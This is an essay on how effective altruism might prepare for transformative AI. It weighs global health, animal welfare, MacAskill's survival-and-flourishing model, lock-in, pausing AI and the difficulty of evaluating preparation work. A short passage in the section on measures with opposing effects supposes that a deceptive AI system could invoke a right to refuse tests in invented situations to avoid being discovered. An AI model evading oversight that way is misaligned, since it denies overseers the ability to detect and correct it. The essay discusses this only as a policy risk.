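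If AI could make a programme redundant, the calculation should shorten the period in which the programme works, while still counting the full lives of the people it saves. A malaria net protects a child for a few years, and the child can live long after AI arrives. Nets therefore lose little of their estimated value, but a 20-year plan to train more doctors could lose a lot.

Education is more exposed, because much of its measured benefit comes from higher earnings decades later. One reply to *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* cites an estimate for software that teaches children to read and count. Vadim Albinsky of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found the software about 11 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, even after several cautious adjustments. An eight-year-old who uses it today will start work in the 2030s, when AI may have changed what employers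 pay for. Reading would still be worth learning, but an estimate that relies on future wages should account for that possibility.

AI could also improve some programmes. Häberli mentions two studies of AI tutoring in African countries that found very large effects. The charity HealthLearn has an app that teaches health workers in Nigeria and Uganda simple practices, such as starting breastfeeding immediately after birth. One of its engineers reports that people still write the courses by hand, partly to win approval from government agencies and nursing councils. HealthLearn estimates, using its own model, that the app has been cost-effective, although outsiders would be better judges. If AI later writes better courses, a charity that already has the approvals and thousands of users could deliver them sooner than a newcomer.

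That is one way for AI's gains to reach poor countries, and it takes early work by people who may know little about AI. Medicine has a similar problem. An AI system might design a cheap malaria vaccine, but somebody still has to pay for the trials, manufacture the doses and keep them cold on the way to a village. Donors could promise now to buy treatments that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to use their AI on diseases whose victims have little money.

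Income is harder to share across borders. A public fund that pays every American a dividend from automated factories does not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to one of those factories. People in global development could usefully study who owns such funds. Funders should count the work already under way outside effective altruism before calling work on AI and poverty neglected. One person who replied to Häberli observed that many people outside effective altruism already study how to use AI for development, while few effective altruists could advise a student who wanted to join them.

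### Animals and the missing 20%

Dickens argues for work on AI for animals in a review of AI projects he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He thinks aligned AI will probably be good for animals, because almost everyone cares about them to some extent and advanced technology should make meat without slaughter cheaper than farming. But if the chance of a good outcome is 80%, the chance of a bad one is still 20%, and work on AI for animals gets far less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. He concludes that, if cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to spending, the next dollar does more good in work on AI for animals than in AI safety.

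The assumption about spending means that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Suppose AI safety has a budget of 100 and work on AI for animals has 5, in line with the review's figure of under 5%. Suppose also that AI safety has a weight of 1 and the animal problem has a weight of 0.2, for Dickens's 20%. A dollar for animals then does 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 units of good, four times as much as a dollar for AI safety, which does 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. Taken literally, the argument implies that donors should fund the animal work until its budget reaches 20.

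Returns might fall more slowly than this. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power *e*, a dollar spent on animals is worth 0.2 × 20^*e* times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

| Value of *e* | Animal dollar compared with AI safety dollar |
|---|---|
| 0 (returns don't fall) | 0.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.9 times |
| 1 (Dickens's assumption) | 4 times |

The two are equal when *e* is about 0.54, so the conclusion still holds after a moderate error in the assumption but not a large one. Dickens himself qualifies it with a "maybe".

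The assumption is weakest for very small fields, where it implies that the first dollar is almost infinitely valuable. MacAskill suggests in a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that returns probably rise at first, then level off. A lone researcher with no colleagues or data may achieve little until others join. A tiny budget is therefore a reason to look for good projects, but it doesn't show that any exist.

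The weight of 0.2 is a bigger problem. Dickens's 20% applies only to futures in which AI is aligned. If misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over, the chance of an aligned future that is bad for animals is 10%, which is one-fifth of the chance of takeover, so the weight is right. If the chance of takeover is 90%, the chance of a bad aligned future is only 2%, and the weight falls to about 0.02. The animal dollar is then worth less than half as much as the AI safety dollar, even with Dickens's assumption about returns. If the chance of takeover is 10%, the animal dollar is worth 36 times as much. These calculations also make the large assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad and equally easy to prevent.

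The 80% figure is also open to question. In the discussion of Häberli's post, an animal advocate argues that most of the world is close to indifferent to animal suffering, as the legality of foie gras and bullfighting in many countries suggests. AI that reflected those values might protect pets but ignore chickens.

Dickens suggests that advocates could persuade AI companies to test how their models treat animals' interests, and to include animal welfare in training and in model specifications. People at AI companies told him that getting a company's attention isn't very hard, and one leading developer already uses such a test. But he doubts that current training methods will work on superintelligence. If they fail, AI won't care about people or animals, and the advocates' work will have been wasted. He also suggests three to six months of research to find plans that could succeed within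 a few years, since most existing plans need much longer.

Work on farms is different because factory farming may not outlast the transition. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence changes the world beyond recognition, and that no plausible future has both transformative AI and factory farms. If that is right, only the years before AI arrives should count towards the value of a campaign to get hens out of cages, as with the 20-year health programme. Many campaigns would still look good. One reader of Häberli's post estimates that the Shrimp Welfare Project, which promotes stunning shrimp before slaughter, is 64,300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, ignoring those charities' effects on animals. This figure would fall by only half if the world were certain to end in ten years. The estimate depends on very uncertain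 guesses about what shrimp feel, but if it is even roughly right, the project would still rank above GiveWell's top charities over a shorter horizon.

Animal organisations have begun to revise their plans. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* calls on advocates to change their strategies. Wild Animal Initiative, which works on the welfare of animals in nature, has published initial thoughts on transformative AI that it describes as very early. Either animal advocates or AI safety researchers could try to persuade an AI company to consider chickens, so each group might leave it to the other. Animal funders should probably take responsibility for this work, because AI safety funders can meet their own goals without it.

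## Whether preparation should take priority over alignment and pausing

People in every cause can take AI into account without giving up their own work, but a funder with one more grant to make has to choose between preparation, alignment research and a campaign to pause AI development. MacAskill makes his most detailed case for ranking preparation alongside alignment in *Better Futures*, a series Forethought published in August 2025.

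### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make humanity more likely to survive, which means avoiding a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or AI takeover. The other is to improve the future if humanity does survive, which he calls flourishing. Alignment research mostly helps with survival, while preparation in the narrow sense mostly helps with flourishing, because rules for digital minds or outer space matter mainly if humanity keeps control.

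Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) combines the two in a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought sets "best feasible" at the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes a person thinks possible, and "almost worthless" at within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A dictatorship that keeps 5% of the possible value therefore counts as a failure to flourish, while one that destroys nearly all of it counts as a failure to survive. Forethought leaves out benefits before 2100 because it argues from longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the distant future matter most.

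MacAskill's example uses numbers close to his own views. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

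The general formula for this ratio is:

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

The ratio equals 1 when S and F are equal, so the factor further from 100% is always the bigger problem. The estimates Forethought considers reasonable give ratios from 1.9 (S at 65%, F at 50%) to 9,801 (S at 99%, F at 1%), and Forethought leans towards about 100.

Few people would put F as low as 10% without some argument. MacAskill thinks most people's idea of utopia, a society like today's without its worst flaws, may be only a small improvement on the present compared with what is possible. This is a philosophical judgement that nobody can measure. Someone who thinks a rich, peaceful and democratic civilisation would achieve half of what is possible gets a ratio of 4 instead of 36.

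The model also requires F to be positive. A reader in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expects future people to differ so much from people today that the future has an expected value of zero. On that view, survival is worth nothing by itself, and only work on the quality of the future does any good. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

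### What the ratio leaves open

A ratio of 36 does not mean that the next dollar does 36 times as much good, because the expected value of the future is S times F, and equal proportional gains in either are worth the same. A grant that raises S by 1% of its current value, from 80% to 80.8%, raises the expected value from 8% to 8.08%, and so does a grant that raises F by 1%, from 10% to 10.1%.

| Change to one factor | Gain if applied to S (points) | Gain if applied to F (points) | F compared with S |
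|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it by 1% of its current value | 0.08 | 0.08 | Equal |
| Raise it by one percentage point | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 times |
| Close 1% of its gap to 100% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 times |

Forethought prefers the measure in the last row, which fits the usual method of asking how much good comes from solving a given share of a problem. But closing 1% of the gap in F means raising F by 9% of its current value, while closing 1% of the gap in S means raising S by only 0.25%. If the two are equally hard, work on flourishing does much more good. If raising F by 9% is 36 times as hard as raising S by 0.25%, the next dollar does the same good whether it is spent on F or S.

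The size of the gap matters more for a long programme than for a single grant. S can rise by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%, while F could rise tenfold. A movement that expects to spend billions of dollars over decades could use up the room to improve survival, but one grant would use very little of it.

Another of Forethought's arguments for flourishing is that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely to be badly run, so its future is worth less. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would reach 19% of its potential if it survives. The badly run world has a 38% risk and would reach 1%. On average the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as in MacAskill's example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The future they save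 is worth 1.9% of the best on average, about a fifth of what the simple model implies.

This is a good argument if catastrophes come mainly from incompetent governments and reckless companies. It is weaker if alignment is just a hard technical problem, which even a well-run world could fail to solve. Forethought also considers a case that points the other way, in which very efficient AI algorithms are possible. They would make a takeover more likely, but a civilisation that survived could do more with its computers. Forethought finds this less convincing and calls the question debatable.

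### When takeover looks likely

Some people think AI takeover is much more likely than MacAskill does. Someone who puts it at 80% and ignores other catastrophes would set S at 20%. If F is still 10%, preventing takeover entirely would gain eight points, and making the future perfect if we survive would gain 18.

| S | F | Gain from ensuring survival (points) | Gain from perfect flourishing (points) | Ratio |
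|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 |

The higher risk quadruples the value of solving survival and cuts the value of solving flourishing to a quarter, so the ratio falls by a factor of 16. Flourishing still has the larger scale in the second row, which is surprising because MacAskill concedes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that his case may look very weak to people who expect takeover. Under his model, such people can dismiss flourishing on grounds of scale only if they also think the future would be fairly good after survival, or if they put the risk of takeover above about 90%.

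But people who expect takeover have a stronger argument than the table suggests. Many of them think humanity will survive only if it stops or greatly delays the development of superintelligence. If they are right, nearly all the futures in which preparation could matter include a long delay, during which people could do much of the preparing. Preparation would still be important but not urgent, so a funder could reasonably spend on securing the delay first.

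### Why the gains have to last

The case for flourishing also depends on whether anything people do now can change the distant future. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the long-run value of a change into three factors. Significance is the average value it adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the decision. Suppose a law does one unit of good a year for 50 years, and there is a 20% chance that nobody would otherwise have passed it. Its expected value is 1 × 50 × 0.2 = 10 units. If it lasted a million years, the same calculation would give 200,000 units. But somebody else would probably have passed a similar law in that time, so contingency would fall as persistence rose.

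Critics object that early effects "wash out", or fade over time. *Summary*, a forum post on the philosopher David Thorstad's *The Scope of Longtermism*, reports that he doubts long-lasting effects are common, because there are few established examples and some of those have other explanations. The post also covers his worry that people can't predict whether a lasting effect will be good or bad.

People who make the wash-out objection usually treat extinction as an exception, since nobody can undo it. MacAskill questions this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He thinks that if humans died out but other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as a human one, preventing extinction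 is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

The same reasoning applies to preventing AI takeover. Misaligned AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so preventing takeover has lasting value only if human civilisation would be better. Someone who thinks that nobody can predictably improve the quality of the distant future therefore has little reason to fund alignment for that future's sake. This is a strong reply to a funder who uses the objection only against preparation. But people can predict more confidently that humans would do better than an AI with arbitrary goals than they can predict which of two space treaties would lead to a better galaxy.

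### Lock-in and how it could happen

Lock-in would stop effects from washing out, because it makes a state of affairs very hard to change. Forethought adopts a definition by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might keep changing for centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the future was.

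MacAskill accepts that few past actions have had such lasting effects. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually comes to rest. AI could help history settle into a lasting state in several ways. Rulers who want to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to enforce it, give it control of the army and police, and store copies in many places. They could also periodically reload the original copy to check that its successors still followed the constitution. Advanced technology might let rulers live indefinitely or design digital citizens who would never want to rebel. A single world power would have no rivals to overthrow it, and groups that settled other star systems might find them easy to defend.

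Temporary power can become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold on for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then secures another 40, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether its power lasts depends mainly on whether its rulers can keep reducing the danger to themselves. Suppose the government has a 20% chance of falling in each of these periods. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, the chance that it is still in power is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and this keeps falling towards zero. But if the chance of falling halves each time, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on, the government has about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely.

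MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation. The mechanisms are plausible if AGI arrives and someone uses it to stay in power, but they are much better at preserving a dictator's wishes than at preserving a modest improvement to a treaty.

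That difference affects what people should prepare for. Preventing a bad lock-in is easier to justify than choosing permanent rules for everyone, and MacAskill doesn't want to commit to a particular ideal society. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a very good future. He thinks it would probably have little existential risk, many moral outlooks, thoughtful decision-making and plenty of open options. Viatopia would still have to last for some time, so people would need to stop anyone from ending it too soon.

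There are reasons to care about preparation besides longtermism. Saving a country from 50 years of dictatorship benefits the people who live there, even if the effects disappear within 200 years. But a funder who relies on that benefit can't also use the 36-to-1 ratio, because the model behind it counts only effects on the distant future.

### How neglected the work is

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour. It also expects the difference to last, because most people want to stay alive. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans is worth about $3.3 trillion, because it prevents 330,000 deaths in expectation. Governments won't spend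 that much, but they will probably spend more than they do now as the danger becomes clearer, whereas no comparable group of voters wants better use of resources outside the Solar System.

Actual figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and there seem to be no reliable totals for money or staff in either field. A few partial figures are available:

- Dickens writes that on some of the enormous issues beyond alignment, only one person in the world is working.
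- His review of AI projects gives a quick estimate that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as safety research.
- He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates.
- He lists seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, and some of them have at most one full-time employee's worth of people doing it.
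- Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to work such as safety, monitoring and compliance and is moving more than 100 further employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

These figures support MacAskill's claim that many areas of preparation are neglected compared with technical safety. They are much weaker evidence that preparation is more neglected than political advocacy, including campaigns for a pause, because advocacy is also a tiny field, with seven small teams.

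MacAskill makes a stronger claim in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, that newcomers generally do more good in these areas than in AI safety. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a forum post from February 2026, argues even more broadly that work on improving good futures is more valuable at the margin than reducing existential risk. Its author now works for Forethought.

The shortage of organisations and fellowships, which MacAskill describes as "much less absorptive capacity" than AI safety has, limits his claim. If each of the first 20 people to study digital rights would do five times as much good as another alignment researcher, but nobody could employ or supervise any more, his claim would hold only for those 20. A funder can infer from the field's neglectedness that early contributions could be valuable, but the number of such contributions depends on absorptive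 capacity.

Forethought thinks savings are especially useful for people waiting for an opening, because Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of these areas. Two months later, Rose said his team wanted more applications, which suggests that the shortage is at least partly of people with projects. If so, someone who can found an organisation is more valuable to the field than someone who can donate to one.

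### Whether the work can succeed in time

Tractability is the weakest part of the case, and MacAskill says it stops him from ranking flourishing above survival with any confidence. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which it thinks roughly cancels the advantage in neglectedness. Both guesses are so wide that the combined effect of tractability and neglectedness could be a factor of anything from 0.1 to 10. If that factor is 1 and the difference in scale is about 100, flourishing should be about 100 times as good an investment. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". That caution is sensible, but it suggests that Forethought doesn't fully trust its own numbers.

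There are good reasons to expect low tractability. A single company can pay for alignment research and a single city can stockpile protective equipment, but a rule about AI rights or star systems needs many governments to agree, and some of the people who must agree would lose from it. The case for waiting also applies to problems that arise late in an intelligence explosion. Forethought accepts that this often calls for a large discount, but thinks the work can still be worthwhile after a 90% discount.

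Forethought answers that tractability rarely varies as much as scale or neglectedness. Suppose doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Few problems are much less tractable than that unless they are impossible or nobody has any idea how to start. Work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and its supporters made progress by studying simpler versions of the problem in existing systems. People can do the same with the character of current models or with the rules for asteroid mining.

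The difficulty with this comparison is that AI safety took many years to become a field with dozens of organisations, and preparation may not have that long. Dickens sees "no visible path" to solving problems such as digital sentience, AI-enabled coups and moral error before transformative AI arrives. He agrees that these problems are extremely important and more neglected than alignment, but argues that early work adds little if transformative AI can help solve them. If it can't, for example because values get locked in, he argues that people have little hope of solving them in time.

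Dickens grants that his argument would fail if AI arrived late enough for early work to succeed but too soon for people to put it off. He calls this unlikely because it is "rather specific". But he also estimates a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five years, which leaves at least a 25% chance that it takes longer. A five-year project could succeed in any of those later scenarios, and in many of them people would need to begin now or soon. This covers a broad range of dates, so the exception is more plausible than Dickens suggests.

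The dilemma also treats each problem as either solved or unsolved. Requiring armies to buy robots from several suppliers could prevent one kind of coup, and it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Dickens's objection is much stronger for digital minds, where good rules depend on philosophical questions that may take decades to answer. He says his decision not to prioritise these areas deserved much more attention than he gave it.

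His dilemma leaves two options. People can try to make it more likely that AI will be able to help, for instance by making room for a long period of reflection before any irreversible decisions. Or they can slow AI down, which he prefers. The first option is a form of preparation, and it overlaps with MacAskill and Moorhouse's plans to improve AI advice and get officials to use it.

### The case for pausing first

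A pause appeals to people with different worries because time helps with every problem. Alignment researchers get more years to find a method that works on superintelligence. Governments get time to ratify treaties, courts to decide cases about digital minds, and voters to replace bad leaders. People who don't know which of these problems is most urgent can still support a pause. Dickens calls slowing down "a general-purpose solution to every non-alignment problem", and he thinks a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome for preventing existential catastrophe.

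In the survival-and-flourishing model, a pause could beat more specialised work because it could improve both S and F. Suppose that it raises S from 80% to 85% and F from 10% to 11%. The expected value of the future then rises from 8% to 9.35%, or by about 17%. The same improvement in survival alone would raise it by about 6%, and the same improvement in flourishing alone by 10%.

A long pause would delay medical advances, and some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Dickens replies that if future generations matter about as much as the present one, even a delay of decades does far less harm than extinction. People who care mainly about those alive today could reasonably disagree. A pause would also allow more time for other existential catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, to occur. Dickens reports a widespread view that AI is 10 to 100 times as dangerous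 as all other existential risks combined. If the risk from AI is 20% and everything else adds 1% over a century, a ten-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of other risk. The delay would be worth that added risk if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points.

Getting a pause is harder than showing that it would be useful. Regulation is popular with the American public, but when Dickens wrote his review it was unpopular in Congress and in the Trump administration. His best evidence that regulation is feasible is that California's legislature passed the safety bill SB 1047, although the governor vetoed it. He also mentions Ord's suggestion that AI scientists could agree among themselves not to build dangerous systems, as biologists did for some recombinant DNA experiments at Asilomar in 1975. The comparison is encouraging, although the biologists did not face pressure from hundreds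 of billions of dollars in investment.

In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace objects to dismissing a slowdown just because it would be difficult. She observes that people respond to enormous obstacles in technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, and she wants them to be as ambitious about slowing AI. She thinks the first guess about whether to try should be "probably", but she has no strong view on whether people should go ahead.

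Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens thinks warnings about AI's importance have led some people to found AI companies or call for a race with China, and he advises campaigners to emphasise that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, which is some evidence that milder forms of advocacy are safe.

A badly designed pause could leave the future worse even if it made survival more likely. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. If a pause raised S from 80% to 85% but lowered F from 10% to 9%, the expected value would fall from 8% to 7.65%. Campaigners therefore need to ask who would hold power when the pause ended, which is one of the questions preparation covers.

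A pause would also change when work should start. If it delayed the deadline for a decision by five years, people could start the slow steps five years later. But it wouldn't delay a space conference that is already scheduled, and the extra time would be of little use if, as Dickens expects, most people didn't spend it on problems such as AI welfare.

### Three routes to a slower explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the intelligence explosion, but not necessarily stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests three ways to do this: giving one group of countries a secure lead, introducing regulation, and starting the explosion earlier.

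With a secure lead, the United States and its allies could slow down during the most dangerous period without being overtaken. They could also promise to share power and benefits afterwards to give rivals less reason to race, though their lead would make that promise easy to break. Building the lead could also provoke a race, and rivals might sabotage the leader's data centres before it got too far ahead.

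ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones kept their pace, the lead would shrink to about a month at most. But ChinaTalk expects China to slow down too, because its companies learn from American models and copy techniques that American companies have already tested. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back new models for longer could even widen the real gap.

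If that is right, the United States could begin to regulate without waiting for an agreement with China, but it would still struggle to pause alone for several years. Ratifying a treaty can take longer than the US lead over China, even on ChinaTalk's more generous estimate.

Regulation could include mandatory tests for alignment and dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, or even welfare rights for AI systems that might have moral status. Such rules would have benefits of their own and slow development as a side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could help countries that ignored them. ChinaTalk's argument weakens that objection for modest American rules, but not for a ban lasting many years.

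Starting the intelligence explosion earlier is the proposal that conflicts most with a pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope an earlier start would make the peak less sudden and give people good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions. Suppose an explosion could start in 2028 and last six years, or start in 2031 and last three. Both would end in 2034, but the earlier start would give people twice as long to use AI's help. It would also leave alignment researchers and governments three fewer years to prepare before the explosion began.

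That would be a bad trade if alignment is far from solved. Nobody knows exactly when AI becomes able to improve itself without human help, so an attempt to start a gentle explosion might start a fast one. Unlike the other two routes, an early start is also incompatible with a later pause, because people can't postpone the explosion once it is under way.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Calls to slow down reached the heads of the leading AI companies in 2026. Employees of those companies wrote an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was still no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also proposed a standards body to test them.

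In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

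Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks for federal legislation, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind everyone. As UA.News and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describe them, its five principles are:

- Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and a regulator can block a dangerous release.
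- Independent evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- The industry paces its progress at the frontier.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it had not made enough progress on safety. Smaller research projects continued. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

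Most of this resembles MacAskill and Moorhouse's regulatory route more than a pause. The companies want to keep building, and they would benefit from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who expects takeover would want a much stronger reason to let development continue at any pace.

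The measures would also help some kinds of preparation much more than others. Six weeks is long enough for a company to fix known security holes, but it is only about 3% of the four years a treaty might take. Evaluators inside companies could be more useful, especially if they looked for secret loyalties and unauthorised uses of powerful models as well as misalignment. Those checks would make coups harder without slowing anyone down.

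The speed limit could help preparation the most, because it targets the intelligence explosion and could last for years. Dickens also favours a ban on AI that recursively improves itself, since he thinks it would prevent the most dangerous progress without blocking the progress most people care about. Neither proposal will work until somebody defines the limit, finds a way to check it and decides what would justify lifting it. Supporters of alignment, pausing and preparation all have reasons to fund this work, which needs a few lawyers and engineers rather than a large new field.

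## Why preparation is hard to evaluate, and how it can be tried

A funder who pays lawyers and engineers to define a speed limit for AI may never learn how much good the grant did. A malaria charity can count the nets it hands out and compare deaths in the villages that received them with deaths elsewhere, but the AI funder can't observe an otherwise identical world in which the lawyers and engineers did something else. Diplomacy and basic research have the same problem, but it is severe for work on preparing for transformative AI.

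### What makes the results hard to judge

The outcome of preparation comes only once, and perhaps long after the work. Suppose a country passes laws to prevent AI-assisted coups. If the laws work, they cut the risk of a coup from 1% to 0.5% a year; otherwise it stays at 1%. The chance of 20 years without a coup is 90% if the laws work and 82% if they don't. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the laws work would raise it only to about 53% after 20 years without a coup.

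Later AI work may make the contribution redundant. A legal scholar might finish a model law on the ownership of AI systems in 2028, and an AI system might write a better one in an afternoon in 2030. Her work would then matter only if a parliament had used it in those two years, or if it had changed what people asked the AI system to write. She could be cited just as often if neither had happened.

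The value of preparation also depends on which scenario occurs. A programme that trains judges to use AI could be very useful if courts have five years to adapt. If they have 30, the judges would probably learn anyway, and if they have six months, few would finish the course. An evaluator looking back sees only the scenario that happened. If AI progress stalls, the programme will look like a waste, although it may have been a sensible bet when the funder made it.

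Funders who can't observe the final outcome often count something else, such as papers, trained fellows or meetings with officials. These measures may not track the goal. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for epidemics, with the United States first and Britain second. Both later lost more people per head to COVID than many countries ranked far below them. Countries earned points for laboratories and written plans, but these were of limited use when leaders acted late.

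Measurement can also distort what people work on. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill writes that it is "seductive" to focus on bringing in more money and people, because progress is easy to track. He thinks metrics are much less helpful for improving a movement's culture. For example, a space institute that had to report numbers might train 50 fellows and neglect the official who will draft the treaty.

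The hardest case is when nobody knows whether the work does good or harm.

### Measures that solve one problem and worsen another

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of measures with opposing effects. One is merging AGI development into a single project. The project would face less pressure to cut corners on safety because no rival could overtake it, but there would also be no rival to stop whoever ran it from seizing power.

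Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing projects bring a 20% risk of AI takeover and a 5% risk that a few people seize power, and that a merger changes both risks to 12%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and don't overlap, the merger lowers the total risk only from 25% to 24%. If it cuts the risk of AI takeover only to 14%, the total rises to 26%. Someone who thinks rule by a few people is half as bad as AI takeover would favour the merger in both cases. Whether to favour the merger therefore depends on a moral judgement as well as on small differences between risks that nobody can measure.

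The other example is giving rights to AI systems, which might reduce their motive to seize power but limit the methods for aligning them. For instance, if AI systems had a right to refuse tests in invented situations, a deceptive system could use that right to avoid discovery.

The paper describes other technologies with opposing effects. AI surveillance could identify people planning a coup or a biological attack, but it could also help an authoritarian government find dissenters. AI systems that enforce treaties could make promises between rivals credible, but the treaties might last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them.

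An organisation that measures only the effect it cares about could report steady success while making the world worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against treating any one issue as if it were the only one that matters. It is more sensible to judge packages of measures. For example, merging AI projects into one is easier to endorse if several governments oversee the merged project and its models refuse to help anyone seize power. That package is also harder to achieve, and a campaign for it might win the merger but not the safeguards.

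Dickens worries less about imperfect laws, because legislatures can amend them. In a brief review of historical examples, he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not. This is reassuring about safety tests that a parliament can revise next year, but much less so about measures that change who holds power, because the people who gain power can block amendments.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

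Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty cluelessness. Hilary Greaves argues in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness* that unknown good and bad effects cancel out in simple cases, so people can ignore both, but that this reasoning fails in complex cases.

In a simple case, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when several people get home, and so perhaps which children they conceive. A descendant of one of those children might start a war or prevent one. There is no reason to think that helping is more likely to lead to war than not helping, so it is reasonable to treat these possibilities as balanced and judge the act by its foreseeable effects.

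In a complex case there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, merging AGI projects into a single one would predictably reduce racing but also concentrate power further. A range of probabilities can represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a merger would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and the evidence supports any probability of good from 30% to 70%. The merger's expected value then lies anywhere from −40 to +40.

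That range is different from a tie. If two options are exactly tied, adding one unit of good to either makes it the better one. Adding one unit to the merger only changes its range to −39 to +41, so we still can't tell whether merging is better. Treating the range as zero would ignore that the decision could be very good or very bad.

Some philosophers reply that a careful person should still settle on one probability, however rough, because she has to act. If her best guess is 55%, the merger is worth 10 units. She can then decide, but a small change in a number she can barely defend would reverse her decision. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes the underlying problem as uncertainty about our uncertainty, meaning that people don't know how closely their picture of the world matches the real probabilities.

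The same paper sets out two other responses. Under subjective consequentialism, the right act is the one a person has reason to believe will have the best consequences, whatever actually happens. She isn't to blame for bad luck, but she has no guidance when her reasons favour neither option. Under rule consequentialism, she follows a good general rule instead of calculating the effects of every act, but somebody still has to work out which rule is best, and that raises the same uncertainty.

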